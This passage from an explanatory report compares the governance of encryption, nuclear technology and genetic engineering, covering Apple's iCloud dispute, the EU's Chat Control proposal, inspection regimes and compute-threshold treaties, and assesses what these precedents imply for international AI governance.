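The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police. It argues that judges should be able to authorise searches of online data, as they already can for a suspect's home or car. Apple questions whether the 2016 law can be used to control which security features a company offers, and whether the aim requires this much interference with privacy.

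The police have a point that the notice preserves access they already had, since before 2022 they could read most British iCloud backups with a warrant. Opponents also have a point, because to maintain that access Apple would have to hold keys for everyone who uses the feature, not only suspects, and it designed the feature so that it would not hold them.

Apple says it has never built a back door and never will. Martin suggests that Apple in effect complied by withdrawing the feature. British customers who already use it will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, though as of November Apple had set no deadline. They will then lose the stronger protection without anyone having built a back door. A suspect can still encrypt files with another program before uploading them, so the withdrawal mainly helps the police get data from people who rely on whatever protection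 Apple offers.

### The European Union's message-scanning proposal

Since 2022, the European Union has been arguing over a proposal, which opponents call "Chat Control", to detect child sexual abuse material in private messages. The European Commission's original version would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. Since a company cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages in transit, the scanning would have to happen on the user's phone before encryption.

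Scanning pictures on the phone itself is another attempt to remove the hazard and keep the value. The phone would compare each picture with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images and report only the matches, so nobody would need a spare key to the messages. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, considers this kind of matching effective and compatible with privacy. But *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), which shares several authors with *Keys Under Doormats*, argues that it amounts to mass surveillance, because a phone that can look for one kind of picture can look for any other if someone changes the list. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and abandoned it the next year after strong criticism.

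Negotiators have now provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), another anoni.net digest. They could still change this before agreeing on a final text. The remaining dispute is about messages that companies can already read.

Companies may scan those messages voluntarily under temporary rules. The previous rules lapsed on 3 April 2026 because the Parliament and the member states could not agree on an extension. Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, had expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. In July the EU adopted new rules that last until April 2028. WhatsApp and Signal, which use end-to-end encryption, are exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning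 regime until 2028* (2026).

At least nine governments want the permanent law to leave companies free to look for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual abuse. The Parliament wants companies to look only for known images, only in the accounts of specific users and only with advance approval. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, describes this approval as a judge's permission and reports that governments were considering bypassing the Parliament's negotiators.

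The distinction between known and new images matters because software identifies known ones more accurately. Matching a known image rarely goes wrong. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) describes how matching relies on a database of verified material. For a new picture or conversation, software has to estimate whether the content is criminal. If it examined a billion innocent pictures a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 a day. But matching cannot find a child whose abuse has only just begun, which is why governments such as France and Hungary insist that detection also cover grooming.

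The talks were due to finish on 8 December 2026. The campaigner Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning just before governments met on 2 December to settle their position. That day the journalist Markus Reuter (2026) wrote in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that negotiators still disagreed on important points. If the talks fail, the temporary rules will continue until 2028.

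Excluding encrypted messages also lets companies avoid scanning simply by encrypting their services. Meta made end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Facebook Messenger in late 2023. The American centre that collects reports of online child abuse received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the fall came from a new practice of combining related reports, and the centre put the number of separate incidents in 2024 at 29.2 million. Meta's change probably accounts for part of the remaining difference. The reports lost through that change would have led to some rescues and arrests, but nobody can say how many, since most reports lead to neither.

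## What comparative studies conclude, and how they apply the cases to AI

Researchers have compared the governance of these technologies for at least two decades, and many of the recent comparisons are meant as advice on AI. Researchers largely agree that nuclear material is easier to control than software, but disagree about which of the two AI resembles. Few can show that the controls they recommend caused the results they describe.

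### From nuclear material to computer code

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' 2016 volume grew out of work on nuclear weapons. According to Rosner's *Preface*, the organisers held workshops on dual-use technology in general, decided the subject was too broad, and narrowed it to three fields. Acton wrote about nuclear technology, Herbert Lin about information technology, and Harris about biology.

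Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, ranks nuclear technology as the easiest of the three to govern, biology second and information technology last. Only 15 countries had enrichment or reprocessing plants. Countries that coordinate their export controls on biology had to list more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment, and about 15 billion devices were connected to the internet. Everyone had also known since 1945 that nuclear weapons could kill huge numbers of people, while cyberattacks had not yet killed anyone. Harris concludes that governments rarely accept limits on their own technology unless many lives are at stake or they get something valuable in return.

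By "information technology" the volume mostly means cyber weapons, so its conclusions apply only loosely to encryption.

Harris also lists 27 kinds of control and gives examples of where they exist. Nuclear technology has 22 of them (one only in part), biology has 25 and information technology has five. Biology has the most controls but is harder to govern than nuclear technology, so the number of controls is a poor guide to how well they work. International inspection is one of the two that biology lacks.

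The volume suggested that the 2015 agreement with Iran might be a model for strengthening the nuclear rules, because it included new monitoring technology and deadlines for settling disputes over access. The United States left the agreement in 2018 even though inspectors had found Iran in compliance, so the agreement's weakness was political.

### Physical things and information

Vermeer's 2024 RAND study compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing their governance as a model for governing AI, but also because they differ in useful ways.

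| | Security or safety risk | Dual-use | Hard to enter the field | Physical assets to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering (around 1975) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that controls last longer when the people affected agree on what the controls are for, that they work better on physical things than on information, and that governments need the cooperation of the private sector.

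The first lesson rests partly on a contrast between two cases in genetics. At Asilomar, a fairly small group of scientists discussed a technical safety question and reached agreement. Editing the genes of human embryos raised ethical questions and involved many more people. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, in breach of existing rules. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it.

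The internet is Vermeer's best example of partnership. The American government paid for the early research and then left the technical standards to engineers. This later worked against the government, when the engineers refused its request to change the standards to make lawful surveillance easier.

Vermeer concludes from the encryption case that governments should be wary of any AI policy that depends on stopping the spread of software or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They should also avoid policies that set national security against the economy. Vermeer thinks encryption controls worked at first because the NSA won academics' agreement, and failed when that agreement broke down. The early success is doubtful, however, since the agency's voluntary review changed very few papers.

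Vermeer then matches possible futures for AI with these models. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, something like the nuclear system might work. If it poses little risk, the internet is a better guide. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer recommends the approach used for genetic engineering. This last match is the weakest, because the Asilomar pause depended on a small community, and the community developing cheap AI would be enormous.

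### Does inspection make the difference?

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. For each, it describes the purpose, the powers, who makes decisions and a case of suspected cheating.

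The main conclusion of the comparative studies is that an AI agreement would need strong inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it with a secret programme that employed more than 50,000 people. Other governments learned how large the programme was only when two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

The contrast between the IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention is smaller than it seems, since an exile group rather than an inspector revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant in 2002. But the IAEA could then send inspectors, which the convention didn't have. Inspection may be more useful for following up a tip than for making the first discovery.

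Inspectors also have little power to punish violators. Wasil and colleagues point out that the chemical weapons inspectorate suspended some of Syria's membership rights for using chemical weapons, but Russia protected Syria in the UN Security Council.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines the design of inspections using a larger sample, a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, each side used its own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an international body's inspectors 47% of the time, and those bodies relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did.

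They propose a new AI inspectorate that would monitor computing continuously and visit sites when something looked wrong. It would be difficult to staff, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The database helps to show what negotiators usually choose, but not which choices prevented cheating.

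### Lessons from a poor match

Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice on AI and found that many do not depend on a close resemblance between nuclear technology and AI. Some borrow vocabulary, such as "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rival countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Others use the 1946 plan for international ownership to argue that governments can at least consider radical ideas.

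A third group looks for warnings. Toby Ord, for example, studied the spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that a leading AI laboratory should not postpone safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system. Its ideas would probably leak, and its rivals would be too close behind to leave much time for that work.

Hatz argues that even a poor match between nuclear technology and AI is useful, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is reasonable, but it makes the analogy hard to test, because it counts as useful whether the two technologies are similar or different. The review also left out works that discussed the analogy without making recommendations for AI, which probably excluded some sceptics.

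### The case that chips are like uranium

Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments use these chips as a chokepoint. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the most advanced ones or the machines needed to produce them. Governments could register each chip, license large buyers and require hardware that blocks training beyond a set amount. This would prevent a dangerous model from being trained, which matters because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

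Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) drafted a treaty along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the draft, training that used more than 10²² arithmetic operations would need monitoring, and training that used more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. The treaty would cover groups of chips with the capacity of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip.

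An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them run at 40% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years

A group of chips just below the limit would therefore be too slow for a banned run, but it could finish a run of 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring is supposed to start, in about 18 days.

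The obvious weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb does not fall like this. If the plutonium needed fell threefold a year, the IAEA's 8 kg threshold would have to drop to 33 grams after five years.

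Governments could lower the limits to keep up, and Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regular reviews by experts. But MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so the treaty's limit equals only 48 to 160 home computers. If the limit fell threefold a year, it would reach a single home computer in about four or five years; if it fell sixtyfold a year, it would get there in about one. A wide safety margin at the start would let governments wait longer before lowering the limit.

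To deal with this, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The chokepoint would then depend on suppressing ideas, which the NSA failed to do in the 1970s. The 2026 dispute over code-breaking suggests that AI companies may be easier to restrain than professors were, but the ban would also have to cover universities and hobbyists.

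### The case that AI spreads like cryptography

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that chips are a finite input and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. They think the resemblance to nuclear technology mostly ends there. A model that helps chemists find drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent, and no setting allows one use and blocks the other. Anyone can copy a published model, and a little further training, called fine-tuning, can remove its safeguards. Private companies also dominate the field. They produced 51 notable models in 2023, while governments produced two.

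*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. For a model trained at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, that is less than 10²², so the treaty's monitoring would not apply. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, or make an existing model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, and neither necessarily involves a large training run.

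Another objection is that the amount of training does not measure the danger. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that regulators have moved too easily from claiming that advanced research needs a lot of computing to claiming that computing indicates how useful a model would be for weapons.

However, Klyman and Piliero exaggerate how clear the nuclear boundary is when they describe enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing plutonium as unique to bomb-making. Some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, civilian plants have reprocessed fuel, and making ordinary reactor fuel already involves most of the work of reaching weapons grade. Negotiators set the threshold at 20% enrichment because they needed to draw a line somewhere.

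Supporters of chip controls could reply that governments can choose a workable line for AI too. But the number of training operations gives only a rough idea of what a model can do, while the enrichment level shows how close uranium is to being usable in a bomb. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is difficult to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI.

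The code-breaking results of 2026 support both sides. A general-purpose model found the two published weaknesses, and regulators could not have identified it as a code-breaker by counting its training operations. That fits the comparison with cryptography. But only a few companies reported having models capable of this, and they could restrict access to the unpublished findings, which fits the chokepoint argument.

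The two positions may describe different stages. Chips are a chokepoint for whoever trains the most advanced model first, but a much weaker one for people who copy it, adapt it or match it later with better methods. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If that is right, controls on training might provide a useful delay, but other measures would have to be ready when it ended.

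### How recent proposals use the precedents

The IAEA is the most popular model. In February 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a conference in New Delhi that the world may need something like it for AI, with the ability to "rapidly respond to changing circumstances", according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). The IAEA is a fair precedent for international coordination but a poor one for speed, because governments took four years to set it up and six to agree on stronger inspection powers after discovering Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

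In May OpenAI supported an American-led international body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The closest precedent for American leadership is the Baruch Plan. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that rivals will not think an agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. China's reaction would probably depend on whether American companies had to accept the same inspections and limits.

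Al Ramiah and colleagues make a factual mistake that favours their case. They credit the IAEA's monitoring with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants in the early 2000s, but the exile group revealed the first plant, and inspectors deserve credit for investigating it.

Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that an agency that knew where the biggest data centres were and could inspect them would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI, just as the IAEA's knowledge of Iran's uranium did not prevent a war.

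Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, uses the precedent more carefully by asking which of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI. One of the most promising is a database of news reports, research papers and other public information, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by companies is somewhat harder. The IAEA's central method is checking a compulsory inventory. The AI equivalent, a compulsory list of the chips in each data centre, is the least feasible for now because no authority can demand it. The tools that depend least on legal powers are therefore the easiest to apply to AI.

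The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would require an executive council, at first just the United States and China, to approve surprise inspections unanimously, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the draft's precedents, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Even then, Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that countries tend not to request such inspections when a great power protects the suspect.

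Klyman and Piliero suggest that AI companies should assess the risks of new models as scientists do for gain-of-function research. But the American rules for that research work mainly through federal grants, so AI companies that don't need grants would have little reason to follow similar rules unless a new law required it.

Asilomar was an implied model for a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Vermeer writes that even many of the letter's signatories ignored it. The biologists of 1974 were asking a narrow question about their own experiments, but nobody had a comparably precise question whose answer would end the AI pause.

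*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to a clearly defined scope. This is correct, but the negotiators had a list of gases to work from, and they widened the scope several times. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) rightly attributes the treaty's success partly to identifiable alternatives and recommends similar cooperation on AI. For AI, an equivalent alternative would be a safer kind that does nearly everything people want from the dangerous kind, and nobody has yet shown that one exists.

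*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares CFCs with the environmental damage caused by AI's energy use. This is the closest match between the historical cases and AI, though also the least dramatic. The emissions from that use are a by-product hazard, since a data centre can run the same model on cleaner electricity.

Finke considers when a ban should end, a problem that hardly existed for CFCs. Few people want CFCs back, but a limit on AI would also delay medicines and other benefits, so its members would want to know what would lift it. Finke surveyed eight sets of agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke proposes a fixed period during which a new organisation decides what would make further development safe. A member could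 leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre has taken about that long.

### How much a few cases can prove

These studies all rely on a few famous cases, and nearly every study includes nuclear technology. Hatz's 43 works mostly interpret the same events, so they are not 43 independent pieces of evidence. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about drawing conclusions from a single case.

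Vermeer's table compares four cases on four yes-or-no characteristics, so it covers at most four of the 16 possible combinations. Nuclear technology and encryption are both risky and dual-use, but they differ in the cost of entering the field and in whether there are physical assets to control. Comparing them therefore cannot show which difference made nuclear controls more successful. The distinction matters greatly for AI because training an advanced model is expensive but copying one is cheap.

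Classifying a single case differently can change the result. Vermeer counts genetic engineering in 1975 as not dual-use, while Harris treats biology as a leading example of dual-use technology. If Vermeer's table followed Harris, genetic engineering would differ from encryption only in having physical assets. That would be a much better test of Vermeer's second lesson, although it would still be only one pair of cases.

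Many outcomes also have several possible causes. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposal to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection in one place to fears that inspectors would learn companies' secrets, and in another to the American complaint that cheats could still hide their work. Both reasons may be true, but someone designing an AI treaty would draw opposite lessons from them, because the first suggests that the inspections were too intrusive and the second that they were too weak.

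Choosing famous cases adds another bias. People remember technologies that caused disasters or seemed about to, and tend to forget those that worried experts for a few years and proved harmless. Recombinant DNA is a rare exception. Vermeer describes the Asilomar process as widely regarded as a success, yet researchers later found no evidence of the harm it was meant to prevent. It is therefore unclear whether the precautions prevented an accident or the risk was small to begin with.

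Larger datasets do not solve this problem. A database of treaties includes only agreements that governments concluded, so researchers cannot use it to explain why other negotiations failed. The 1946 plan for international control of nuclear energy, which several AI proposals resemble, would not be in it.
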